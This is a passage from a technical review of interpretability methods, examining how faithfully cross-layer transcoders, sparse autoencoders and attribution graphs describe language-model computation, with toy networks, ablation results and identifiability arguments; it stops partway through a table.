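An exact match between a replacement model and the original on one input does not guarantee that they share a mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. They compare the match to approximating a curve near one point. Suppose an MLP squares its input, so it returns 9 for an input of 3. One transcoder triples its input and also returns 9. Another doubles its input and returns 6, so an error node adds the missing 3. A third always returns 0, so its error node adds 9. All three replacements now match the MLP, though none of them squares its input. If the input rises to 4 and the error nodes stay fixed, the MLP returns 16 and the replacements return 12, 11 and 9.

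A harder test is to drop the error nodes and let the replacement model compute its own attention. In the 18-layer model, the largest cross-layer transcoder chose the same top token as the original on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy tokens, the researchers used only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. An early error can also disrupt the computations in all later layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model, where replacing only late layers changed performance little but replacing all layers degraded it.

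Researchers also use more lenient measures that count partly successful replacement. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes doesn't come from error nodes. Unlike the completeness criterion for ordinary circuits, it doesn't test for backups. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph built with a cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With ordinary per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for this method, reports about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models.

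High scores mean little of the explanation is missing from the graph, but they don't show that the explanation is right. The transcoder that triples its input has no error at 3, so it would score perfectly there.

### Perturbing features in the original model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. They change a feature's activation and calculate how that would alter the MLP outputs over a range of layers. They then insert the altered outputs into the original model and run the later layers. They keep the attention patterns fixed.

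One of the researchers' clearest tests uses the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one set of paths that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of how the model works out the digits.

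For a broader test, the researchers ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on downstream features with the influence the graphs predicted. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.72. That is substantial agreement, but the comparison used only the ranks of the absolute values, so it did not check whether each effect had the predicted sign or size.

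Part of the agreement may also come from the set-up. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same weights the researchers used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that such effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If A raises B, B raises C and C raises "DAG" in the graph, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so researchers learn more from checking whether C and "DAG" fall too.

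Agreement at those later steps was weaker. The researchers made the same change in both models and compared how their internal activations shifted. One layer later, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The discrepancies then compounded, gradually in direction and much faster in size, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales its activations after a change and the replacement model doesn't.

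In their case studies, they often had to set features to large negative multiples of their original values to change the output. Reversing the sign of the "say _A" group (features for saying A as the second letter) hardly affected the "DAG" prediction, but setting the group to −5 times its original value did affect it. They also tried intervening over several layer ranges and reported the range with the largest effect.

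Their explanation is that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the intervention has to overcompensate. That is plausible, but a result that depends on a multiplier chosen after the fact can confirm only the direction of an effect. A large enough multiplier may also change the output for reasons unrelated to the graph. Applying the same multipliers and the same search over layers to irrelevant features would help to rule this out.

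### When a transcoder skips a step

The ability of one feature to write to many layers makes graphs shorter, but it may also allow a cross-layer transcoder to leave out steps that the original model takes. A small hand-built network shows how. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and should return 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. Its first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),
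g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If c and d differ, one of g and h is 1. The second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

In 2026, researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs to this network. The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features detected the four inputs for which the answer is 1 and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 on the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 on the other fifteen. A graph made from such features shows the answer coming directly from the inputs, although the network has to compute e, f, g and h first.

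Cutting the connection between the layers would expose the mistake, because the network would then always return 0, whereas the graph predicts no change. An unusual input can also expose it. On (2, −1, 1, 1), e is 2 and the network returns 1, but all four shortcut features of the kind above return 0.

The training objective favours this shortcut when it reconstructs the outputs as well as separate features would. The objective penalises each active feature according to its activation and the combined length of everything it writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4, or 2, whereas four separate features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Having an active feature write to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature.

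It is harder to tell how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. Ameisen and colleagues report a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer, so it did not show this interaction. The researchers say that the cross-layer graph is unfaithful if the original model does contain the interaction.

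The researchers who built the toy network also studied how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, which has "sell" at the end of a list of verbs. With ordinary transcoders, the graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling", and suppressing the same features in an invented licence had a similar effect. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which made the recitation look like pure memorisation. The interventions are good evidence that the verb features affect the model's output, but they don't show which graph is closer to the full mechanism.

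In GPT-2 Small, the same researchers found more than three times as many active cross-layer features in the first layer as in later ones. Ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. The evidence from a larger model is mixed. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. Their method keeps 360 features active for each token across all layers, without fixing how many each layer gets. The third layer received 13.8 on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last received only 0.9. The shortcut argument predicts both results. But layer 16 received the most features, and from layer 5 to layer 27 the layers that were harder to reconstruct generally received more. Some early features probably replace later ones, but the transcoder has not collapsed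 the whole computation into the first few layers.

### Transcoder features and plain neurons

One way to avoid reconstruction errors is to build circuits from the neurons inside each MLP. Researchers had rarely done this because they expected such circuits to be too large to understand.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons with SAEs put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the MLP's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons together. Using the activations before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones when calculating gradients, closed the remaining gap.

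Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example on whether "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" or "has". When they left about 200 neurons intact and set the others to their averages, the model kept nearly all of the logit difference between the two verb forms. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. The attribution method relies on a simplified model, but they ran these ablations on the original, so the result applies directly to that model. They chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four simple sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs, which is too narrow a range to show that most behaviours have small neuron circuits.

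In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They called a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the open transcoders they examined, neuron features accounted for between 38% and 83% of all feature activations two-thirds of the way through the model. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

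The researchers also compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to very small changes in their input. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, their responses had a similarity of only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone reached the same figure. The remaining features, which distinguish a transcoder from a list of neurons, reached only about 0.05, but they might still predict the effects of larger changes, which this test did not cover.

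More accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee predictions closer to the original model's either. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models from each layer's most active neurons and trained a simple linear correction for them. The neurons reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but they gave predictions closer to the original model's.

Transcoders do find some things that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the feature that best detected the phrase and looked at the text on which it fired most strongly. Transcoder features fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain whether the model uses those features in its own computation.

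### How the dictionary changes the features

If a circuit's features depend on arbitrary choices in training the dictionary, the circuit may describe the dictionary more than the model. One check is to train two dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this with transcoders for a layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other. With about 32,000 features per transcoder, 9,800 (30%) had a match, but with a million, only 22,000 (about 2%) did.

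Neuron features made up about half of the repeatable features in the largest dictionary and more than three-quarters in the smallest. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of features active, many of the other features had also stayed close to their random starting directions. Most features in a second type of transcoder moved much further during training, so this problem depends partly on the method.

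A feature without a match may still be meaningful, since two dictionaries may divide the same concept differently. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature fired on all twelve, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. One prompt's graph might therefore contain a "say during" feature that is missing from another's, even if the model uses the same mechanism for both. Grouping features by hand helps, but the result depends on who does the grouping.

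The rule for activating features also affects which layers seem important. Zhuo and colleagues compared transcoders for Qwen3-8B that had the same number of features but different activation rules. One rule gave each layer exactly 10 active features per token, a second gave between 0.9 and 14.4, and a third gave between 1.4 and 28.5. Because the original model was the same each time, the number of features that a graph shows in a layer is weak evidence of how much of the computation happens there, unless the pattern holds when the rule changes.

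### Carrying a finding back to the original model

Ameisen and colleagues defend circuit tracing as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can use a graph to hypothesise that one feature activates another, which makes a certain token more likely, and then test this by intervening on the original model. This is a good reply to many of the objections. A method that often leads to wrong hypotheses can still be useful if the right mechanisms are hard to find by other means and the tests can distinguish right from wrong. For example, without the graph for 36+59, few people would have thought to suppress the last digit separately from the size of the sum.

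The reply is weaker when the graph omits a step. In the toy network, a researcher could confirm that the inputs affect the answer without learning that the second layer depends on e, f, g and h, because the graph has no node to test. Checking for skipped steps requires testing something outside the graph, for example by ablating the MLPs between two connected features. If the output changes even though the graph shows no computation there, the graph is missing something. Comparing the graph with one built from neurons or ordinary transcoders can suggest where to look.

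Researchers can also set conditions for a mechanism before they trace it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study of whether language models plan rhyming words in advance. To count as a plan, a feature had to represent the word before the model wrote it and causally affect the model's choice of that word. A feature that only predicted the rhyme would fail the second condition, even if it looked convincing in a graph.

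A graph supports stronger predictions than this, because its edges have numerical weights. Suppose a graph predicts that ablating feature A will lower feature B's activation from 5 to 3, and that each unit of B adds 0.4 to the logit for "DAG". If A has no other route to the output, the logit should fall by 0.8. The researcher records this prediction, fixes the layer range and the strength of the intervention, and then ablates A in the original model. A fall of 0.7 is good evidence for this part of the graph. A fall of 0.1 suggests that the model compensates or that B affects the logit much less than the graph predicts, and a rise means that the graph has the wrong sign for the effect. The sizes of the changes in B and the logit are more informative than whether B switches off entirely.

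The researcher should then repeat the ablation with attention free to change. If the logit falls by 0.7 when attention is fixed but hardly changes when it is free, the path in the graph is real, but the rest of the model cancels out its effect. The finding would hold for the original model only under fixed attention, and the researcher could not claim that A matters to what the model writes in ordinary use.

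## When one feature switches another on or off

Ablating feature A may switch off feature B, a layer or two later. Whether B switches off depends on what A does, but also on B's type of gate and how close B's input was to the gate's threshold before the ablation. In a diagram, however, the result looks like one part of a mechanism controlling another.

### Three kinds of gate

The encoder of an SAE or transcoder gives every feature a score p, which is higher the more the activation points in the direction that the feature reads. The gate turns this score into the feature's coefficient z. Three rules are common:

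- **ReLU:** z = p if p > 0, and z = 0 otherwise.
- **JumpReLU:** z = p if p > θ, and z = 0 otherwise, where θ is a positive threshold that training sets for each feature.
- **TopK:** z = p if p is positive and among the k largest scores at that token position, and z = 0 otherwise.

Public dictionaries use all three activation functions. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that the GPT-2 dictionaries they studied use ReLU, Google's Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU and Llama Scope uses TopK.

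Under ReLU, a feature's coefficient is already close to zero when the feature is about to switch off, so the output changes continuously. If the feature's score falls from 0.01 to −0.01, its coefficient falls from 0.01 to 0. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 1, a fall in the score from 1.01 to 0.99 takes the coefficient from 1.01 to 0. The score changes by 0.02 in both cases, but the coefficient changes about 100 times as much under JumpReLU.

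TopK also makes the coefficient jump, and a change in one feature's score can switch another feature off. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 3.0, 1.01 and 1.00. The first two are on. If the third score rises to 1.02, the third feature's coefficient jumps from 0 to 1.02 and the second's drops from 1.01 to 0, although the second feature's score hasn't changed.

### A crossing with almost no effect

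In a replacement model, feature B might have a score of 1.05 and a JumpReLU threshold of 1.0, with upstream feature A contributing 0.16 of that score. Removing A lowers B's score to 0.89, below the threshold, so B's coefficient falls from 1.05 to 0.

Suppose B adds 0.02 per unit to a logit difference of 3.0. Switching B off lowers the difference by 1.05 × 0.02 = 0.021, or 0.7%. Removing A also lowers another feature, C, from 6.0 to 4.0. C stays well above its threshold, but it adds 0.5 per unit, so its drop lowers the logit difference by 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, or a third. A researcher who looked only for features that switched off would report B and overlook C.

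Crossing a gate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect on behaviour. It would matter if B added 2.0 per unit instead of 0.02, because switching B off would then remove 2.1 of the 3.0. The effect would also be abrupt, since removing 31% of A's contribution would leave B on with a coefficient just above 1.0, while removing 32% would switch it off. A gradient-based attribution score would not capture this jump, because the gradient describes how B responds while it stays on.

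A formula from Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, separates the two parts of such a change. Let g be 1 if the feature is on before the intervention and 0 if it is off, and let g′ and p′ be the gate state and score afterwards. Then

z′ − z = g(p′ − p) + (g′ − g)p′.

The first term is how much the feature would have changed if its gate had stayed as it was, and the second is the change due to the gate. For B, the first term is 0.89 − 1.05 = −0.16 and the second is −0.89, so the change in B's score accounts for only 0.16 of the fall of 1.05. Sun derived the formula for ReLU, but the algebra is the same for any gate that passes the score on unchanged when open.

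### When the SAE only reads

In a replacement model, later layers receive B's output. Researchers often instead run the original model, feed a copy of one activation to an SAE, and note which features are active. The model itself continues with the original activation, so B's output isn't part of the computation.

In that case, removing A moves the original activation by 0.16 along the direction that B reads, if that direction has length 1. The drop of 1.05 in B occurs only in the SAE's description of the activation. If B also writes along that direction and no other feature changes, the SAE's reconstruction error changes by 0.89 to make up the difference. If later layers respond to that direction at 0.02 per unit, the logit difference changes by 0.0032 in the original model, compared with 0.021 in the replacement model.

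When removing feature A switches feature B on or off, the jump is in the sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) description of the activation, not in the model's own computation. Researchers can make the computation jump too by writing the SAE's altered output back into the model, but then they are testing a change to the model that removing A didn't cause.

### How often features cross

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how common these switches are. Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two consecutive layers, for versions of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two very small open language models. At 512 token positions in held-out text, Li zeroed each active feature of the first SAE in turn, ran the model on to the next layer, and recorded which features the second SAE selected.

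Zeroing a single feature changed which features TopK selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Even reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. This happens because many features score just below the cutoff, the lowest score that TopK keeps. At a typical position, the nearest unselected feature was 0.008 to 0.018 below the cutoff, in the units of the model's activations.

Small changes in these features' scores then produced large changes in their coefficients. When a feature switched on or off, its coefficient changed, at the median, 5.7 to 10.1 times as much as its score. In the ablations that changed which features were selected, the features that switched accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change across all coefficients.

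In the ReLU dictionaries that Li tested, zeroing a feature moved at least one other feature across zero in 69% of cases, not much less often than in the TopK dictionaries. But the features that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change, a much smaller share than in the TopK dictionaries. The formulas predict a gap of this kind, but the gate may not explain all of it, because the two kinds of dictionary also differed in their training data and software.

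If about four in five ablations switch another feature on or off, a researcher who ablates feature A and then looks for one that switched will usually find one, whatever A does. Naming feature B in advance makes the test harder to pass, because each SAE had 32,768 features and only about one switched on per intervention. Even then, B may have switched mainly because its activation was already close to the cutoff.

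Li compared ways of predicting which features an ablation would switch on in one Pythia-70M pair, telling each method how many to pick. Picking the features nearest the cutoff identified 43% of those that switched on. Picking the features whose scores the ablation was predicted to raise most identified under 3%. Adding the predicted change to every score and reranking the features identified 85%. The features whose scores an ablation raises most rarely switch on, because most of them start too far below the cutoff.

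Which features clear the cutoff also depends on the SAE's training run. Li trained SAEs on the same layers from different random starting values and tried to express the connections between one SAE's active features using the features of another. The translation recovered 85% of the connections' squared strength when it could use all of the second SAE's features, but 47% when it could use only the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff restored almost three-quarters of the loss, compared with 11% for a random 10%. So what one SAE represents with an active feature may fall just below the cutoff in another SAE trained on the same model.

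### Predicting the switches and predicting the output

Attribution graphs usually include only the features that were active before an intervention, so they can't show a feature switching on. Li corrected this by applying the predicted change to every feature's score and running the TopK rule again. On the Pythia-70M pair for layers 3 and 4, the median error in the predicted coefficients fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. This is a large improvement if the aim is to know which features will switch.

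Li then tested whether the better predictions also forecast the model's behaviour better. The task was subject–verb agreement, on prompts such as "The author near the cabinets". For each graph, Li wrote the predicted coefficient changes into the model at layer 4 and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the change produced by the real intervention.

| Prediction written into the model | Mean error in the logit difference |
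|---|---|
| Graph that keeps the original selection | 0.146 |
| Original selection plus randomly chosen features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Graph that selects features again | 0.285 |

The graph that was better at predicting switches was worse at predicting the output, and was also worse than assuming that nothing happened. Before seeing the result, Li had required its error to be less than 80% of the other graph's, but it was 195%.

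The reason is the same as in the example of feature B. When one TopK feature replaces another, the SAE removes one direction and adds another, both at roughly the size of the cutoff, however small the original disturbance was. On the public TopK pairs, the part of the description that came from switching features was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the entire change in the model's activation. The reconstruction error changed in the opposite direction and cancelled the excess. Li's behavioural test kept the old reconstruction error, so the excess remained. A check on the code confirmed that the exact coefficients reproduced the real effect when combined with the new reconstruction error.

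The test therefore shows why it is a mistake to treat a switch in the SAE as an equal change in the model, but it doesn't rule out that switching sometimes matters. It covers only one task on one pair of SAEs. Li dropped a second task, on repeated sequences, because the model preferred the right answer on only 44% of trial prompts.

Rewording a prompt can also change the active features without changing the answer. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap for GPT-2's SAEs averaged 0.37 across layers, or about 11 shared features out of 20. For Gemma 2 2B's SAEs it was 0.78, or about 17 or 18 shared features. GPT-2's most likely next token changed in only 21% of these swaps. These figures give only a rough idea of how much features change when behaviour doesn't,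 because a feature can drop out of the top 20 while staying active, and the top token's probability can change even when the token stays the same.

### Counterexamples with a network's own gates

The gates in a dictionary are added to the model, but many networks also have their own ReLU units. When one of these switches on or off, the network's computation does change. But the number of units that switch can be a poor measure of the consequences, as Sun showed with two small examples.

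Sun asked whether a fixed linear operation on a network's features can reproduce the effect of a change to its input, such as rotating an image's colours. "Failure" here means no such operation exists.

In the first example, a network turns a number x into two features, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Reversing the sign of the input flips every gate that can flip. An input of 3 gives (3, 0) and −3 gives (0, 3), so one unit switches off and the other switches on. There is still no failure, because swapping the two features reproduces the change exactly for every input.

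In the second case, the failure occurs even though no gate flips. The network computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and the change doubles x₁ and triples x₂. Positive multipliers never reverse a sign, so all the gates stay as they were. The change raises the output from 1 to 2 on the input (1, −1) and from 1 to 3 on (−1, 1). No fixed operation that receives only the original output can reproduce this, because it would have to turn 1 into both 2 and 3.

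Sun also compared flips with performance in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, using colour rotation and a form of blurring at three depths. For each of the six combinations, Sun measured how well the best linear operation reproduced what the later part of the network would have computed from the altered image. This score's correlation with the number of flips was +0.49, which wasn't statistically significant. Its correlation was −0.83 with the share of the total change that came from flips, and −0.89 with the part of that share that the later layers could detect. Six points are too few to show which of the last two measures is better, but the results suggest that the size of a flip and its effect on later layers matter more than the number of flips.

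### Thresholds in Phi-2

Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, gives a more favourable case. The study examined what keeps most MLP units inactive on ordinary text in Phi-2, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Tuomi calls the nonlinear function in each unit, GELU, a gate. GELU is smooth, so a unit's activation doesn't jump at the threshold, and "firing" here means an activation above 0.5.

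The residual stream has an average direction that is largely the same for all prose. Tuomi proposed that this direction constantly inhibits the MLP units. To test this, Tuomi scaled the stream's component along it at one layer and measured how many units fired and how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the KL divergence from the unedited model (0 if the probabilities are the same). The control removed an equal amount along a random direction. Tuomi also tried moving the component onto another direction instead of removing it, which kept the size of the activation about the same.

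The table gives the results at layer 10, where about 1% of unit activations were above 0.5 to begin with. The last three rows use 23 documents and the others use 39.

| Edit to the average direction | Change in share firing (percentage points) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | +8.6 | 0.519 |
| Halved | +2.3 | 0.040 |
| Doubled | −0.9 | 0.060 |
| Control: equal amount removed along a random direction | +0.15 | 0.022 |
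| Moved onto a random direction | +7.8 | 0.484 |
| Moved onto a copy with its coordinates shuffled | +8.4 | 0.950 |
| Moved onto layer 18's average direction | +0.3 | 0.004 |

Removing the direction increased firing about ninefold and changed the output more than 20 times as much as the control did. Layer 18's average direction, which is very similar to layer 10's, was an almost perfect substitute. The same edits had almost no effect on firing in a copy of the network with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction holds the units below threshold and that the model's predictions depend on it.

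It is weaker evidence that the output changed because the units fired. Both measurements follow from one edit to the residual stream, which attention heads and every later layer also read. Changes in firing also don't closely match changes in the output. Halving the direction changed firing more than doubling it did, but changed the output less. Moving the component onto the shuffled copy had about the same effect on firing as removing it, but did nearly twice as much damage to the output. To separate the causes, a researcher could make the same edit while holding the MLP units at their original activations. Any remaining damage would not have come through those units.

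Tuomi also produced the switching without editing any activations. Repeating one token many times makes the model's normalisation step shrink the average direction. At layer 24, the share of units with a positive activation then rose from 9% to 79%. Input text alone can therefore cause the switching, although text this repetitive is rare. When the input instead cycled through the first four tokens of a document, normalisation returned to about its usual level.

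### Features that block a report

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of whether a language model can tell that someone has altered its activations. Researchers added a direction for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model often reported one when they had injected a concept and never when they hadn't.

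The researchers used transcoders to look for features that pushed the answer towards "No", and selected the 200 that did so most strongly. They call these "gate features" because the features block a positive report, not because of activation thresholds. Many of these features were most active when there was no injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger.

To test them, the researchers calculated how far each feature was from a target value and added that difference, along the feature's output direction, to the original model's MLP output. When they reset the "No" features to their values from runs without an injection, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead gave the features their injected values in a run without an injection, the model reported a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The features are thus necessary for most of the model's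 reports and sufficient for some.

As a comparison, the researchers did the same with the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes". Changing these had almost no effect in either direction. This is a useful control because it uses the same number of features, selected in the same way, so strongly promoting an answer isn't enough by itself to explain the result. The control would be stronger if both sets of features had also been changed by equally large amounts.

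After the researchers reset the "No" features, the model could still often name the injected concept. When they began its answer with a claim to have detected a thought, it named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset. So the features matter much more for reporting a thought than for identifying it.

The researchers also tested what weakens the "No" features by ablating earlier features that respond to the injection. The activation of the highest-ranked "No" feature roughly doubled in six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Ablating other upstream features left it close to its original level. But ablating the top-ranked features that respond to the injection lowered the detection rate only modestly. The upstream features' effect on the "No" feature was much clearer than their effect on behaviour, perhaps because hundreds of thousands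 of them each contribute a little.

The highest-ranked "No" feature weakened during those injections but was still strongly active. As with feature C, a search for gate crossings in those runs would have missed it.

### The missing step for each claim

Suppose a researcher has shown that removing A switches B off, and has repeated the result on new prompts. To claim a circuit, they also need to show that A affects the behaviour through B in the original model. They could measure the logit difference with A removed, then measure it again with A still removed but the original activation along B's direction restored. If the difference falls from 3.0 to 2.2 without A and returns to 2.9 when they restore that direction, most of A's effect passes through it. With the figures from the earlier example, the difference would return only to 2.203. The amount to restore is the 0.16 by which the activation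 moved, because restoring the full 1.05 would repeat the mistake in Li's behavioural test. A successful result would establish only this path, and the other parts of the circuit would still need the faithfulness and completeness tests described earlier.

A claim of scalable discovery still requires measuring how many of the reported connections are real. A program that records crossings will produce a long list for almost any TopK dictionary, since most ablations switch some feature on or off. Testing every pair of features would take a lot of computing, but the researcher could test a random sample of the listed connections in the original model and report the share that are confirmed. They would then repeat this on larger models or dictionaries and record the computing time.

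A claim that B is behaviourally important requires an intervention on B itself. Removing A changes many things besides B, so the resulting change in behaviour can't be attributed to B. Researchers should change B in the original model by an amount that occurs in ordinary use, then compare the effect on the output with the effect of changing a matched control. The introspection study comes closest to this, because its researchers set the "No" features to values recorded in real runs and counted how often the model's answer changed.

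## Whether the circuit found is the only one

More than one circuit can pass the same faithfulness test. Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task, which implies that they have ruled out the alternatives. To borrow a term from statistics, a circuit is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the stated tests.

Whether a circuit is the only one matters most when someone plans to act on the result. If a developer disables one of two circuits for a harmful behaviour, the other may still produce it.

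### Two circuits in an OR gate

A small network reproduces the two-route model from the section on ablation. It receives a number x, which is 0 or 1, copies it into two units, u and v, and returns

y = min(1, u + v).

The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the last step is a logical OR. The table shows what happens when x is 1 and a researcher sets some of the units to zero.

| Units left intact | Output |
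|---|---|
| u and v | 1 |
| Only u | 1 |
| Only v | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Either of the two units is a fully faithful circuit by itself, so neither is necessary. The two circuits share no components, and both are minimal.

The circuit a researcher finds may depend on the order of the search. A common kind of search goes through the parts one at a time and deletes each part whose removal barely changes the output. If the network needs only one of two parts, u and v, a search that starts with u deletes it and then has to keep v, and a search that starts with v does the reverse. Two researchers could therefore run the same search in different orders and publish circuits that both work but have no overlap. A computation with ten steps in a row, each with a pair like this, has 2^10, or 1,024, smallest faithful circuits.

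Gradients don't solve the problem. When both units are 1, their sum is 2. The output stops rising once the sum reaches 1, so a slight change in either unit has no effect. The gradient is 0 for both, and an attribution score based on it would make both look irrelevant. A variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the real input. As u and v rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so each unit gets a score of 0.5. But these scores alone can't distinguish a backup from a part that the network needs. The units would get the same scores if the output were (u + v)/2, and in that network removing either unit halves the output.

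Both single-unit circuits fail the completeness test described earlier because each omits the route through the other unit. Only the circuit with both units passes, so adding this test leaves one circuit in this example.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how often several explanations pass the same tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. It examined two strategies. Researchers can first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Or they can start with a candidate algorithm and search for groups of neurons that hold its variables, checking each match with the interchange interventions described earlier.

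Their main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. For the location-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time.

The researchers then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and often more than one label fitted. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. It can be called an OR gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count as true, or an AND gate if only 2 does. Either label is acceptable if the labels in later layers are consistent with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

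For the algorithm-first strategy, they tested only two algorithms:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

These always give the same answer but take different intermediate steps. Both matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways between them.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. In repeats of the experiment with other logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number from 38 to 910,000 for the location-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one location-first explanation. Training a network on more gates at once, up to about four, lowered the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

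These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement between explanations. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers, even if it contained unnecessary parts, so some of the 85 may be larger versions of others. Circuits also did not have to pass a completeness test. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring simpler explanations did not narrow the options to one. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale must show that it does.

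They also consider whether uniqueness is necessary, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that does so. That is reasonable if the explanations agree about every intervention the person might make. In the OR network the explanations can disagree, and a researcher who believes u is the whole circuit will wrongly expect the output to vanish without it.

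### The cost of certifying a circuit's size

Showing that one circuit works is much easier than showing that no smaller circuit works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many experiments each claim needs.

They tested sets of attention heads on tasks that included identifying indirect objects. For each set, they ran interchange interventions at the last token and counted how often the model switched to the source prompt's answer. They considered a set sufficient if its success rate exceeded a threshold, such as 90%.

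A researcher can support the claim that some set of at most three heads is sufficient by finding just one such set that passes the test. Claiming that no pair of heads is sufficient requires ruling out every pair, and GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs.

The cost of confirming a witness depends on how far its true success rate is above the threshold. The average number of tests can't be lower than

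ln(1/α) / D,

where α is the accepted risk of making a false claim and D is the average information that one test provides against the closest case in which the claim would be false. For a single witness with success rate p and a threshold t,

D = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

When p is close to t, D is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them. With a 90% threshold and a 5% risk of error, the formula gives these minimums:

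| True success rate | Gap above threshold | Minimum average number of tests |
|---|---|---|
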